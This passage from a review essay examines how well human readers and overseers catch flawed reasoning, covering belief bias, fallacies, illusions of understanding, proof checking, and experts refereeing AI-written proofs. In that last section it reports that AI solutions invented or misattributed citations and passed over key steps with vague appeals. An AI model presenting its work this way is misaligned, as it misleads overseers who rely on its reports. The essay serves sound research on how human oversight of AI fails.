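People did notice quality, rating good arguments 1.45 points higher, on average, than appeals to authority. But ratings also rose by about a third of a point with each step towards agreement on the seven-point belief scale, so a reader who agreed most strongly would rate the same argument almost two points higher than one who disagreed most strongly. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* reports the same pattern across three experiments.

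The comparison between belief and quality calls for some caution, because the two-point figure covers the entire range of opinion, from "extremely false" to "extremely true", while the 1.45-point figure depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments. If those arguments had been much worse, quality might have had the larger effect.

It is also unclear here whether people's beliefs affect how well they tell good arguments from bad. Deans-Browne and colleagues found that people did this about equally well whatever they believed. But when Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) sorted the ratings into two categories and applied signal detection theory in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, they found that people with stronger beliefs did it better. This may be because people with strong beliefs know more about the subject, but the change in statistical assumptions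 could also have produced the result.

### Who notices a fallacy

Textbooks define a fallacy as a type of argument that persuades people although its reasons are irrelevant or insufficient. Examples include attacking the speaker, appealing to what is natural and claiming that one small step will lead to disaster. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri (2022), in *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy*, review earlier research on why people miss fallacies. Researchers have repeatedly found that readers consider whether the statements are plausible but neglect whether the reasons support the claim, even when explicitly told to judge that connection. People writing counterarguments also tend to dispute the premises rather than the inference.

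Someone with this habit would accept the argument about John Paul II and the Vatican, in which every statement was true. The same research found a modest remedy: participants judged an argument's strength better when they had to rate it separately from the believability of the premises. People can apparently assess an inference more accurately than they do without prompting.

Asking people to think more carefully seems to help less. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri had 58 Finnish volunteers judge fallacies and reasonable arguments, and told them either to go with their first impression or to think carefully. The researchers tracked each person's mouse as it moved towards an answer, since hesitation between two options bends the path. The instruction to think carefully made people slower but did not make them change their minds more often. When people chose the wrong answer, though, the mouse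 tended to drift towards the right one, so part of their judgment was evidently sound.

Open-minded thinking is one of the better predictors of skill with everyday arguments. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires that ask, for example, whether people should ignore evidence against their established beliefs. In Stanovich and West's (1997) Argument Evaluation Test, people rate the strength of arguments within a conversation, and eight philosophy experts' ratings set the standard for strength. Stanovich and West used statistics to separate how closely each person's ratings followed the arguments' strength from how closely they followed the person's own opinions. People who scored higher on open-minded thinking followed the strength more closely. But Deans-Browne and colleagues report that across the whole group, opinions predicted the ratings better than argument strength did.

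A study of 1,325 Finnish adults had similar results. They rated 50 fallacies on subjects such as euthanasia, immigration and nuclear power. One fallacy was that the world should not expand nuclear power because splitting atoms is unnatural. The strongest cognitive predictors of low ratings were scientific reasoning, such as knowing that a correlation need not reflect a cause, and willingness to revise one's views in light of evidence. But people at every level of both still gave higher ratings to fallacies that supported their side.

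However, the main scores covered only the fallacies, so someone could also score well by rating every argument harshly. The ratings were on a five-point scale, so they don't show what share of the fallacies people caught.

Education in argument probably helps somewhat. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri cite evidence that people familiar with fallacies recognise them more readily in real examples. But Berkle, Schmitt and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies*, found that students' success depended on whether an argument's deductive validity and inductive strength matched. When they don't match, it isn't obvious what answer a student should give.

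### When a textbook fallacy is a good argument

Researchers face the same difficulty when they write the answer key. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri began with 63 fallacies and dropped ten after three specialists found them hard to assess or disagreed about them. One argument they describe as a fallacy is that stroking cats relieves stress, so cat owners are more easygoing than other people. If stroking a cat does relieve stress, that is at least a small reason to expect cat owners to be slightly calmer, though it doesn't prove that they are.

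Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, two psychologists who study reasoning, have developed this objection in detail. They argue that many textbook fallacies are sometimes good arguments, and that a reader can't identify the good ones by their form. They judge an argument by how much its evidence should change someone's confidence in the conclusion, which depends on the argument's content. They measure this change with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives.

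Their approach works well for the argument from ignorance, which infers that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a poor argument. "This drug is safe, because our tests found no harm" has the same form and may be a good one. Suppose that before any testing there is a 0.5 probability that a drug is safe, and that the tests correctly clear 90% of safe drugs. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the drug is safe after a clean result:

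P(safe | clean) = P(clean | safe) × P(safe) / [P(clean | safe) × P(safe) + P(clean | harmful) × P(harmful)]

The missing number is P(clean | harmful), the chance that a harmful drug passes. Suppose 50 of 100 new drugs are safe and 50 are harmful. If the tests catch 80% of harmful drugs, they would clear 45 of the safe drugs and 10 of the harmful ones, so the probability that a cleared drug is safe would be 45 out of 55, or about 0.82. If the tests catch only 30% of harmful drugs, they would clear 45 safe drugs and 35 harmful ones. The probability would then be 45 out of 80, or about 0.56, only slightly above the 0.50 before the tests.

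An AI could write "The tests found no harm, so the drug is probably safe" in both cases, but the test results support that conclusion well in the first case and barely at all in the second. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from the form of the sentence. They need to know how often the tests catch harmful drugs, or at least to notice that the AI hasn't said. With the weaker tests, it would take about six independent clean results to justify as much confidence as one clean result from the stronger tests.

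People do seem to consider content in this way to some extent. Deans-Browne and colleagues report that Harris and others (2016) found that people's opinion of an argument from authority depended on how trustworthy and expert the authority was, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. That may also explain why participants in the study of political claims thought so little of the arguments from authority. A president's support for abortion rights is not much evidence about whether abortion should be legal.

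The Bayesian account also makes belief bias in everyday arguments look more reasonable. A reader who is already 90% sure that the drug is safe should be about 92% sure after a clean result from the weaker tests. A neutral reader should be less sure than that, even after a clean result from the stronger tests. If asked how convincing the argument is, the first reader might report the 92% or the two percentage points the tests added. An overseer needs to report the two points, because the rest came from the reader's prior belief. Ratings of "quality" don't show whether people are reporting their overall confidence or the change.

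This defence does not apply to the syllogisms, because Evans and colleagues told students to assume the premises were true and say only what necessarily followed. The conclusion's likelihood should therefore have made no difference to their answers.

### Other people's arguments

People have judged arguments fairly poorly in the experiments so far, but Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think much of this comes from studying people who reason alone. In their view, reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and decide when to be persuaded. They think people are lazy about their own arguments, because they can count on someone else to object, but demanding about arguments from others. An overseer reading an AI's explanation is judging someone else's argument, so if Mercier and Sperber are right, people should be better suited to the job than experiments on solitary reasoning imply.

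In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier, 2016), participants solved a series of reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They were then shown arguments about the same problems, presented as other people's, and asked to evaluate them. One of these arguments was actually their own. Of the participants who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in the other rejected their own argument.

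Participants were more likely to reject their own arguments for invalid answers than for valid ones, so response bias alone does not explain the higher rejection rate. Their scrutiny was selective and picked up flaws they had missed while writing. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri's review includes related evidence that people recognise fallacies better in dialogue or when told to consider the opposite point of view.

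It is less clear why participants became more critical. To make the trick work, Trouche and colleagues had to present a different answer as the participant's own. People therefore believed they were reading a stranger's argument for an answer they disagreed with, and disagreement alone might have made them critical. If so, the advantage would shrink when a reader and an AI agree, which is also when experiments with flawed AI reasoning give most cause for worry. The problems were also short, and participants had already worked through them, whereas overseers often read an AI's argument without having tried the problem first.

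### Contradictions in plain sight

Readers can miss a flaw even when opinion plays no part and the text contains everything they need. Experiments on reading suggest that people could overlook even a contradiction that seems as obvious as the one in the drug-trial summary that ended by favouring the placebo. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) had people read short texts, look for contradictions and rate how well they had understood. Readers often missed contradictions between neighbouring sentences and still rated their understanding highly. The researchers called this the illusion of knowing. It is closely related to the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand how something works.

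One reason is that readers try to make sense of what they read. Deans-Browne and colleagues cite research by Otero and Kintsch (1992) and by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) in which people explained away an inconsistency by adding assumptions. For example, a reader of the drug-trial summary might assume that the last line refers to some other measure of improvement. This habit is useful in ordinary conversation, where most apparent contradictions have an innocent explanation, but it is a hindrance when the reader's task is to find real contradictions.

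Readers may have been similarly charitable to the contradictory arguments in Deans-Browne and colleagues' own study. Each argument had a statement against the conclusion between two statements in favour of it. In one, a case for legal abortion on grounds of women's health was followed by the claim that abortion promotes the idea that human lives are disposable, then by a point about women's rights and the conclusion that abortion should stay legal. Nothing in it answered the objection. Participants clearly found something wrong with such arguments, rating them 0.79 points below good ones, though still 0.66 points above appeals to authority. But the researchers didn't ask anyone to point out the inconsistency. A fair-minded writer may concede a point to the other side, so some readers could have seen the objection and taken it for balance.

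## Why explanations feel understood when they are not

The readers who overlooked contradictions in Glenberg and colleagues' experiments still felt they had understood the text. That feeling can mislead people about their own knowledge and make someone else's empty explanation seem satisfying. Most of the research concerns people's own knowledge, although an overseer's job is closer to judging someone else's explanation.

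### Rating a zipper twice

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure Rozenblit and Keil used. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood how 48 things work, including zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

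The ratings fell by about half a standard deviation, according to a later calculation from two of the original studies (Cohen's d = 0.49, which measures the difference between two averages, not sensitivity). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69% of people started above the group's final average.

People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, or film plots. As Chromik, Eiband and colleagues explain in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), it is clear what counts as a complete answer to a question about a capital, but much less clear when someone has fully explained a complex system. People who can name a system's main parts also tend to assume they know how the parts work. Someone reading an AI's account of a drug trial could similarly think they understand it because they recognise every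 term, even if they cannot say how one statement leads to the next.

Expertise may not protect against this. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not how well they could explain everyday things such as WiFi.

Later studies have also found the illusion, though it was sometimes much weaker. *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. In one experiment in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 156 people rated six devices, explained one and rated all six again. A comparison group of 172 people typed a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device.

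| Devices rated | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| The device people explained | 3.47 | 3.11 |
| The five devices they did not explain | 3.47 | 3.03 |
| All six, after only copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 |

Copying text lowered ratings of understanding about half as much as explaining did, so part of the usual drop may come from rating the same thing twice. Explaining one device lowered ratings of the other five at least as much as it lowered ratings of the device itself. In another of the experiments, with topics from zippers to trade with China, ratings of the explained topic fell by 0.21 points, compared with 0.15 after copying.

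Across the three experiments, the drop for the explained item was 0.11 to 0.20 standard deviations, well below the original estimate. These participants had no test question or expert explanation to show them what they had missed, which may account for some of the difference. But Meyers and colleagues' results suggest that trying to explain something makes people feel less knowledgeable in general, and they can feel this way without knowing where a particular explanation fails.

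### Satisfying explanations that explain nothing

People first overrate their knowledge of zippers before anyone has explained zippers to them, whereas an overseer has an explanation to read. Overrating one's own knowledge and accepting a bad explanation are errors that can occur separately. Someone who admits to knowing nothing about zippers may still accept a bad explanation of them, and someone who overrates their own knowledge may reject it.

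Reading an explanation can also make people overestimate what they know. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports that learners seem particularly prone to this when someone explains something to them. Even a scientifically accurate video can have this effect, according to *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), so people's feeling that they understand an explanation is a poor guide to whether it is good.

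Circular explanations explain nothing. "The drug works because it has a therapeutic effect" is deductively valid, since a statement always follows from itself, but it gives no independent reason to believe that the drug works. A reader who checks only for contradictions or invalid steps will find none.

Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations of psychological findings more appealing. They gave people descriptions of findings, each with an explanation. Good explanations gave a mechanism, bad ones repeated the finding in other words, and either kind could come with neuroscience that added nothing (*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*). In one finding from *Full Stimulus Set for Study 1*, a collection of such materials, babies watch someone place two dolls behind a screen, then look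 longer at the stage if only one doll is there when the screen drops. An invented circular explanation would be that a missing doll holds babies' attention for longer. Adding that "the brain's visual areas" are involved would make this sound more scientific without explaining why the babies look longer.

People without expert training found explanations more satisfying when they contained neuroscience, especially when the explanations were bad. Experts thought the neuroscience made even good explanations worse. When people compared a good explanation with a bad one, they usually chose the good one, unless only the bad one contained neuroscience. Any reference to the brain had the same effect, even without technical jargon. *Idea Technology and Ideology* summarises these results, which come from an initial study and a follow-up by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins.

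*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people also prefer explanations that are longer, list more causes or give the phenomenon a label that explains nothing. Adding neuroscience makes an explanation longer, so length could account for part of neuroscience's appeal. AI explanations can easily have all of these features.

The most serious doubts concern a related claim, that pictures of brains make scientific arguments more convincing. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate that result. Those failures are a reason not to assume that anything to do with the brain will persuade people, though they don't directly undermine the findings about text.

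### Empty reasons, from photocopiers to apps

An experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) suggested that a reason can persuade people even if it has no content. A researcher approached 120 people at a library photocopier and asked to go first, with either five or 20 pages to copy. Some people heard no reason, some heard "because I have to make copies", and some heard that the researcher was in a rush. For the small request, 60% agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty one and 94% when given the real one.

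This is weak evidence about how people judge arguments. The 120 people were spread over six conditions, so the gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of only a handful of people. Letting someone copy five pages is also a small favor, which a person might grant without thinking the reason was any good, so it is a different kind of decision from an overseer's approval of a conclusion.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to an AI system in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain it was of its recommendations. The other ten saw empty explanations, such as the claim that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary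 for the algorithm".

Nine people who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with two of the ten who saw no explanations. Eight people in the empty-explanation group felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six in the real-explanation group. Four people in each of these two groups chose the salad the app recommended for lunch, while nobody without explanations did.

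The salad result could easily be due to chance, since a split as uneven as four against none would occur about 9% of the time if the explanations made no difference. The empty explanations also had some content. One included a promise that the recommended meal would give "the best result", and the four people who chose salad after reading the empty explanations said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have believed the promise without being impressed by the reason for it, which was only that the algorithm had calculated the recommendation.

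Other studies of poor AI explanations have found conflicting effects. In a 162-person experiment reported in *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), people who saw potentially misleading explanations of an unreliable system's predictions trusted the system more than people who saw only the predictions. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer people followed the AI when it gave a bogus explanation than when it gave none. Participants leaned towards their own intuitions. The results may differ because people have opinions about songs but could hardly judge the task in *Explaining the Unexplainable* for themselves.

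### Explanations of how a model works

Chromik and colleagues tested whether people who read AI explanations have the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a machine-learning model's estimate of the risk of default. Colours showed how much each fact about the borrower, such as credit history or number of dependents, had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, then wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved. They then answered eight questions about its predictions for other borrowers and saw their results.

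Forty people did this over video with a moderator, and 107 did it online alone. The online group first spent five minutes looking at predictions without explanations. The table shows their average ratings of their own understanding, from 1 to 7.

| Stage | With a moderator | Online, alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
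| After writing how the model behaved | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

A rating of 4 meant that people thought they understood which facts influenced the model more than others. The online group already rated itself above 4 before seeing any explanations. Yet its members answered only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The moderated group did slightly better, with 2.85. People had probably learned something from the explanations, but less than they thought, and most of the online group didn't realise this until they saw their results.

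Participants understood the individual explanations but struggled to work out how typical each was of the model as a whole. An overseer who has read a dozen reasoning traces and feels able to predict the next one could make the same error. The study doesn't show how well people judge whether a single conclusion follows from the reasons given for it.

Chromik and colleagues also cite a study in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the output of explanation tools at face value and failed to use it to find problems, so experts can have this difficulty too.

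Language models seem well suited to producing this false sense of understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that they can arrange reasons and consequences in a neat chain, choose examples close to the user's life and write confidently, so the user sees less need to check the advice elsewhere. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from an AI, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they think its source is an authority. Both papers argue from earlier research on people and do not measure what readers of language models do.

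*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, which means accepting a wrong solution, in people who judged a language model's solutions with or without explanations. The effect of the explanations depended on how well people could solve the problem themselves. Those who knew how to solve it did very well when they saw a summary of the model's reasoning trace. For those who had some familiarity with the problem but weren't confident of solving it, the summary was the worst of the explanations, and arguments both for and against the solution worked best. Those who had no idea how to solve it did better with any of the explanations than with the solution alone.

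The middle group's result is what we would expect from the illusion of explanatory depth if a tidy summary makes people with partial knowledge feel that they have followed the whole solution. But the researchers couldn't assign familiarity at random, so other differences between the people or the problems may have contributed. The last group's result is also evidence against the claim that AI explanations mislead only readers who lack expertise.

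### Asking overseers to restate the argument

Restating an AI's argument in their own words might help overseers see where it fails, much as trying to explain a zipper can show people how little they know about it. Chromik and colleagues' results offer some support. With a moderator present, 48% of participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding after writing down how the model worked. Online, only 25% did, and the average rating fell too little to rule out chance. The moderated group spent about 11 minutes writing, and the online group spent under seven. Chromik and colleagues conclude that self-explanation helps only people who are willing to make the effort. Overseers with a long queue of transcripts may behave more like the online group.

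In *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Kling quotes findings by Fernbach and colleagues on people who supported or opposed various policies. Explaining in detail how a policy would work weakened people's illusion that they understood it and made their views more moderate, but listing reasons for their preference did neither. Asking overseers why they agree with an answer might therefore achieve little. Asking them to explain how each step leads to the next is closer to the task that worked.

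Explaining can help people notice things as well as lower their confidence. Meyers and colleagues cite research in which people who explained why items belonged to a category were more likely to discover its subtle rules than people who carefully described the items. Finding a missing premise is a different task, but it also requires looking beyond what is stated.

None of these experiments asked people to restate a flawed argument and then counted how many found the flaw. Lower confidence is weak evidence that they would find it. If writing about zippers makes people doubt their knowledge of snow, restating one AI explanation might make an overseer warier of all of them. The overseer would then be more likely to reject any explanation, but no better at telling flawed ones from sound ones.

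A restatement can also preserve the flaw. A circular explanation is easy to paraphrase because the paraphrase can be circular too. A reader might also fill in a missing premise while paraphrasing, as with the drug-trial summary's claim about the hospital's current treatment.

In the online half of Chromik and colleagues' study, people lowered their ratings only when they could compare their own predictions with the model's. Overseers could similarly cover an AI's conclusion, write down what the reasons support, and then compare their conclusion with the AI's. A reader who saw only the patient counts from the drug trial would be unlikely to write that the drug certainly works.

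## How often experts catch faulty inferences in proofs and papers

Mathematicians and scientific reviewers learn to check whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given for it, which is much like an overseer's job, and many do so for a living. Most of the people in the experiments so far had no such training. Proofs are a good test of how much this training helps, because a proof has to establish its conclusion with certainty.

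### Students and missing steps

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight American undergraduates four short arguments for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too. The undergraduates were training as mathematicians or mathematics teachers and were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Students from an earlier year had written the arguments for a test, and only one of the four was a valid proof.

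Selden and Selden call one of the invalid arguments "The Gap". It goes roughly like this:

- Suppose n² = 3x, where x is a whole number.
- Then n × n = 3x.
- So n is a multiple of 3.

The last line is the theorem's conclusion, but the second line only restates the first, and neither justifies the third. The same reasoning fails if 3 is replaced with 4. If n is 6, then n² is 36, which is a multiple of 4, but 6 is not. The argument needs the fact that a prime number that divides a product must divide one of its factors. This fact applies to 3 but not to 4, because 4 is not prime.

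On first reading, the eight students rejected the three invalid arguments in 10 of 24 judgments, accepted them in 8 and were unsure in 6. By the end of an interview of about an hour, they rejected them in 18 of 24, and all eight accepted the valid proof, so they had become better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, not just more critical. But the interviewer was also their teacher and kept asking questions that made them look again, so they might have improved much less on their own.

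Many of the students judged an argument by whether it made sense to them, which could mislead them, as the research on explanations would predict. One student liked an argument called "The Converse" and said she could "see it better than the rest". It assumes that n² is a multiple of 3, then states in the next line that n is a multiple of 3, which is what it was supposed to prove. Another student spent 15 minutes on an argument that Selden and Selden call "Errors Galore" and accepted it apart from a slip in notation. Students mostly checked the algebra and symbols line by line, and few commented on whether an argument as a whole proved the right thing.

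Trying the problem first may have helped. Two students had proved the theorem before they read the arguments, and only they pointed out that "The Converse" proved the wrong statement. However, they may have been the strongest students. One of them had also made a mistake when she started her own proof, and she later thought she saw the same mistake in an argument that didn't contain it.

In *Proof validation in real analysis* (2005), Alcock and Weber gave 13 mathematics majors this argument: a larger number has a larger square root, so √n is always smaller than √(n + 1), and therefore √n grows without limit as n grows. √n does grow without limit, but that doesn't follow from its rising at every step. The sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on also rises at every step, yet it never reaches 1. A valid argument would show that √n eventually passes any number you choose, as it passes 1,000 once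 n is greater than 1,000,000.

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008), six of 13 students rejected a flawed argument, but only two had a legitimate mathematical reason. A test that recorded only verdicts would have credited 46% of the students with finding the flaw, although only 15% had found a real one. An overseer who rejects an answer for a bad reason may do no harm that time, but could easily accept the next answer with the same flaw.

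Layout can also affect whether people accept an argument. Weber describes research in which trainee primary school teachers accepted flawed arguments in the traditional two-column format and rejected valid ones written as paragraphs.

### Where mathematicians agree and disagree

Mathematicians do much better than students when an argument is clearly wrong. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock showed six arguments to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at a British university. Selden and Selden had already used four of these arguments.

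| Argument | Main problem | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Errors Galore" | Faulty algebra and an unjustified conclusion | 0 | 9 |
| "The Converse" | Assumes what it should prove | 0 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes of a certain kind | Relies on a false statement | 0 | 8 |
| "The Gap" | Gives no reason for the last step | 5 | 4 |
| The integral of 1/x | Disputed | 6 | 11 |
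| "The Real Thing" | None, according to Selden and Selden | 7 | 11 |

The mathematicians rejected the three clearly flawed arguments every time. The students rejected them 26 times out of 54 (48%) and the valid proof 39% of the time, so they could barely tell the difference. The set had only one valid proof, so these results give only a rough estimate of how often each group rejects valid proofs.

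Five of the 12 mathematicians also rejected the valid proof. At least one objected mainly to how it was written, saying it had most of the right ingredients in the wrong order. Objections to the argument about 1/x were more mathematical. Some mathematicians thought it relied on facts about the number e that its author should have stated or proved. Inglis and Alcock suggest that some readers may have missed problems others saw, or that mathematicians may differ on how much an author can leave out.

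"The Gap" is the most relevant case for overseers. The mathematicians accepted it slightly more often than the students did, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Although expertise helps people spot wrong steps, it could make them more likely to overlook missing ones. A mathematician knows the missing fact about primes so well that the last step may seem complete without it. Similarly, a doctor who knows how patients usually do on the hospital's current treatment might not notice that the drug-trial summary omits this information.

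Weber watched eight mathematicians judge the same four student arguments. They agreed unanimously on only two, with one or two dissenters on each of the others. When an argument gave no reason for a step, they sometimes tried a few examples or came up with an informal reason. This is a sensible way to find out whether a theorem is true, but an overseer who does it may approve an AI's argument for reasons the AI never gave.

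Inglis and Alcock also tracked readers' eye movements. Mathematicians and students spent about the same time reading, but the mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians, who spent more time on the words connecting the formulas.

For the argument about primes, the researchers counted how often readers went back to the previous line and then returned. The mathematicians did this especially often where a line needed a reason that the argument hadn't given. But most of the lines needed one, so part of this difference could be because the mathematicians looked back more in general. The data are consistent with experts putting more effort into finding the missing reasons, but they can't show what a reader was thinking.

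Experts' accounts of how they catch errors may not be a good basis for training other people. Mathematicians in Weber's study said they began by skimming a proof to understand its structure. Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking data showed no sign of this initial skimming, even for a mathematician who said she did it. The proofs were short, however, and readers may skim longer ones.

### Errors planted in medical papers

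Reviewing a scientific paper is closer to most oversight than checking a proof is, because reviewers have to judge how strongly the results support a conclusion. In *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal a made-up report of a migraine drug trial. The report contained ten major and 13 minor errors. Of the about 200 people who reviewed it, 68% did not realise that the results did not support the conclusions.

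More than half of the reviewers recommended rejecting the paper, and many of them must therefore have done so without reporting that problem. Those who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors on average, compared with 17% for the few who recommended acceptance. Reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, since someone who has already found several serious ones has little reason to list the rest. This is less likely to explain the low figure for those who recommended acceptance.

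Training had only small effects in a larger trial. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine planted major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The training was brief, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of years of practice. But the reviewers already had experience and still missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

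Every paper in these trials was flawed, so the results give no false-alarm rates and can't show whether training merely made reviewers harsher.

Reviewers of medical papers seem to be much worse at catching faulty inferences than mathematicians reading clearly flawed proofs, but the tasks were very different. The mathematicians had a few lines to read and one question to answer, while the medical reviewers had a whole paper with many faults and nobody asked them specifically whether the conclusion followed. An overseer reading a long reasoning trace probably faces a task more like the medical reviewers'.

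### Refereeing proofs written by AI

In June 2026, a group of mathematicians tested whether AI systems could prove unpublished results (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They gave ten research problems to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three university systems built on commercial models. The systems produced 39 solutions, and 30 specialists refereed them without knowing which system had written which. At least two referees judged each solution.

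At least one solution passed for seven of the problems, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. For another two, the best solutions took a potentially workable approach but needed substantial repair. No system made much progress on the last problem.

Some failed solutions looked convincing for long stretches. One system tried to determine when an inequality in probability theory holds. It handled the easy cases correctly, but its main argument depended on two results it attributed to published papers. The referees couldn't find either result in those papers, and they constructed a counterexample to one of the results. All three referees recommended rejection. On another problem, a system tried to prove that the answer was no when it was yes, and spent most of its solution checking a condition it didn't need.

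Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes supporting a key claim only with an appeal to "standard arguments". A reader who skims a solution and sees careful detail therefore has only weak evidence that the crucial step is sound. In at least 12 of the 39 solutions, referees also found citations that were wrong, invented or did not support the claim. A referee has to know the literature or look up the source to catch these errors.

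Correct solutions could also be hard to check. One gave so much pedantic detail that the referees had trouble following its argument. In another, a referee questioned an unclear step that turned out to follow immediately from a textbook formula. Like the mathematicians reading "The Gap", the referees had to decide whether each omission was a real flaw or a step any specialist could fill in.

They also had to decide how serious each flaw was. Abouzaid and colleagues told them to call a mistake minor if they would trust a specialist to fix it without needing to check the correction themselves. Some solutions were still borderline, so Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best system's score as six or seven out of ten.

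Most of the refereeing took place at a two-day meeting. Each of the 39 solutions received two or three reports, so the 30 referees wrote about 2.6 to 3.9 reports each on average. If they finished during the meeting, they spent roughly half to three-quarters of a day on each report. The solutions could be up to 12 pages long. Howlett notes that reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, though a paper probably spends much of that time waiting to be read. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told him that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

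Checking even short arguments takes time. Weber's eight mathematicians needed between five and 20 minutes for the four student arguments. When he gave them four harder arguments and up to 45 minutes, five of the mathematicians finished checking only two. Few developers could have experts spend this long on more than a small sample of their models' output.

The referees had some advantages over ordinary overseers. They were specialists in each problem's field, they had a colleague judging the same solution, and they knew they were looking for errors in AI work. Without formal review, it can be hard to know what a system has achieved. For example, nobody formally graded the project's first batch of ten problems, from February 2026. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that AI appeared to have at least partially solved as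 many as eight of them.

### Machine checking and expert labels

A program called a proof assistant can do much of this work if someone writes the proof in a formal language. It checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. It would not accept the last line of "The Gap" until someone supplied the missing fact about primes.

Mathematicians have used computers to check proofs that referees could not fully verify. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. After several years, the head of the refereeing team would say only that he was 99% certain the proof was correct. Hales and his colleagues completed a machine-checked version in 2014.

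People still have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they wanted to prove. If someone entered the converse by mistake, the program would accept a valid proof of the converse. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so checking it takes much less work.

Most arguments about medicine or law can't be checked this way, so researchers still have to ask experts where the reasoning fails. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of correct and flawed solutions to difficult questions, with expert notes on the errors. It covers subjects including medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on logic. The paper describes accurate error labels for long reasoning as "expensive and time-consuming" to produce. For surgery alone, experts labelled 2,383 sentences from 220 AI-written solutions.

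Some of the items proved unsuitable even after this work. Experts marked 222 of 319 items in one medical set as reliable, meaning the question and answer choices were unambiguous and ready to use. The figures were 120 of 192 for Lojban and 40 of 40 for law. In the sets with sentence-by-sentence labels, Recchia and colleagues also left out any sentence that most of the experts hadn't labelled either correct or flawed. This suggests that tests built from such collections leave out some of the hardest cases, and that people may do worse on the ordinary output of an AI system. The figures don't measure how often two experts agree about an error.

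Recchia and colleagues score separately whether a judge rejects a flawed solution and whether the judge finds the right error. Scoring this way would have distinguished the two students in Alcock and Weber's study who had a good reason for rejecting the proof from the four who didn't. In one set of programming items, every argument gives the right verdict on a piece of code but misidentifies what is wrong with it, so a reader who checked only the verdict would accept them all.

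### Errors that nobody chose to hide

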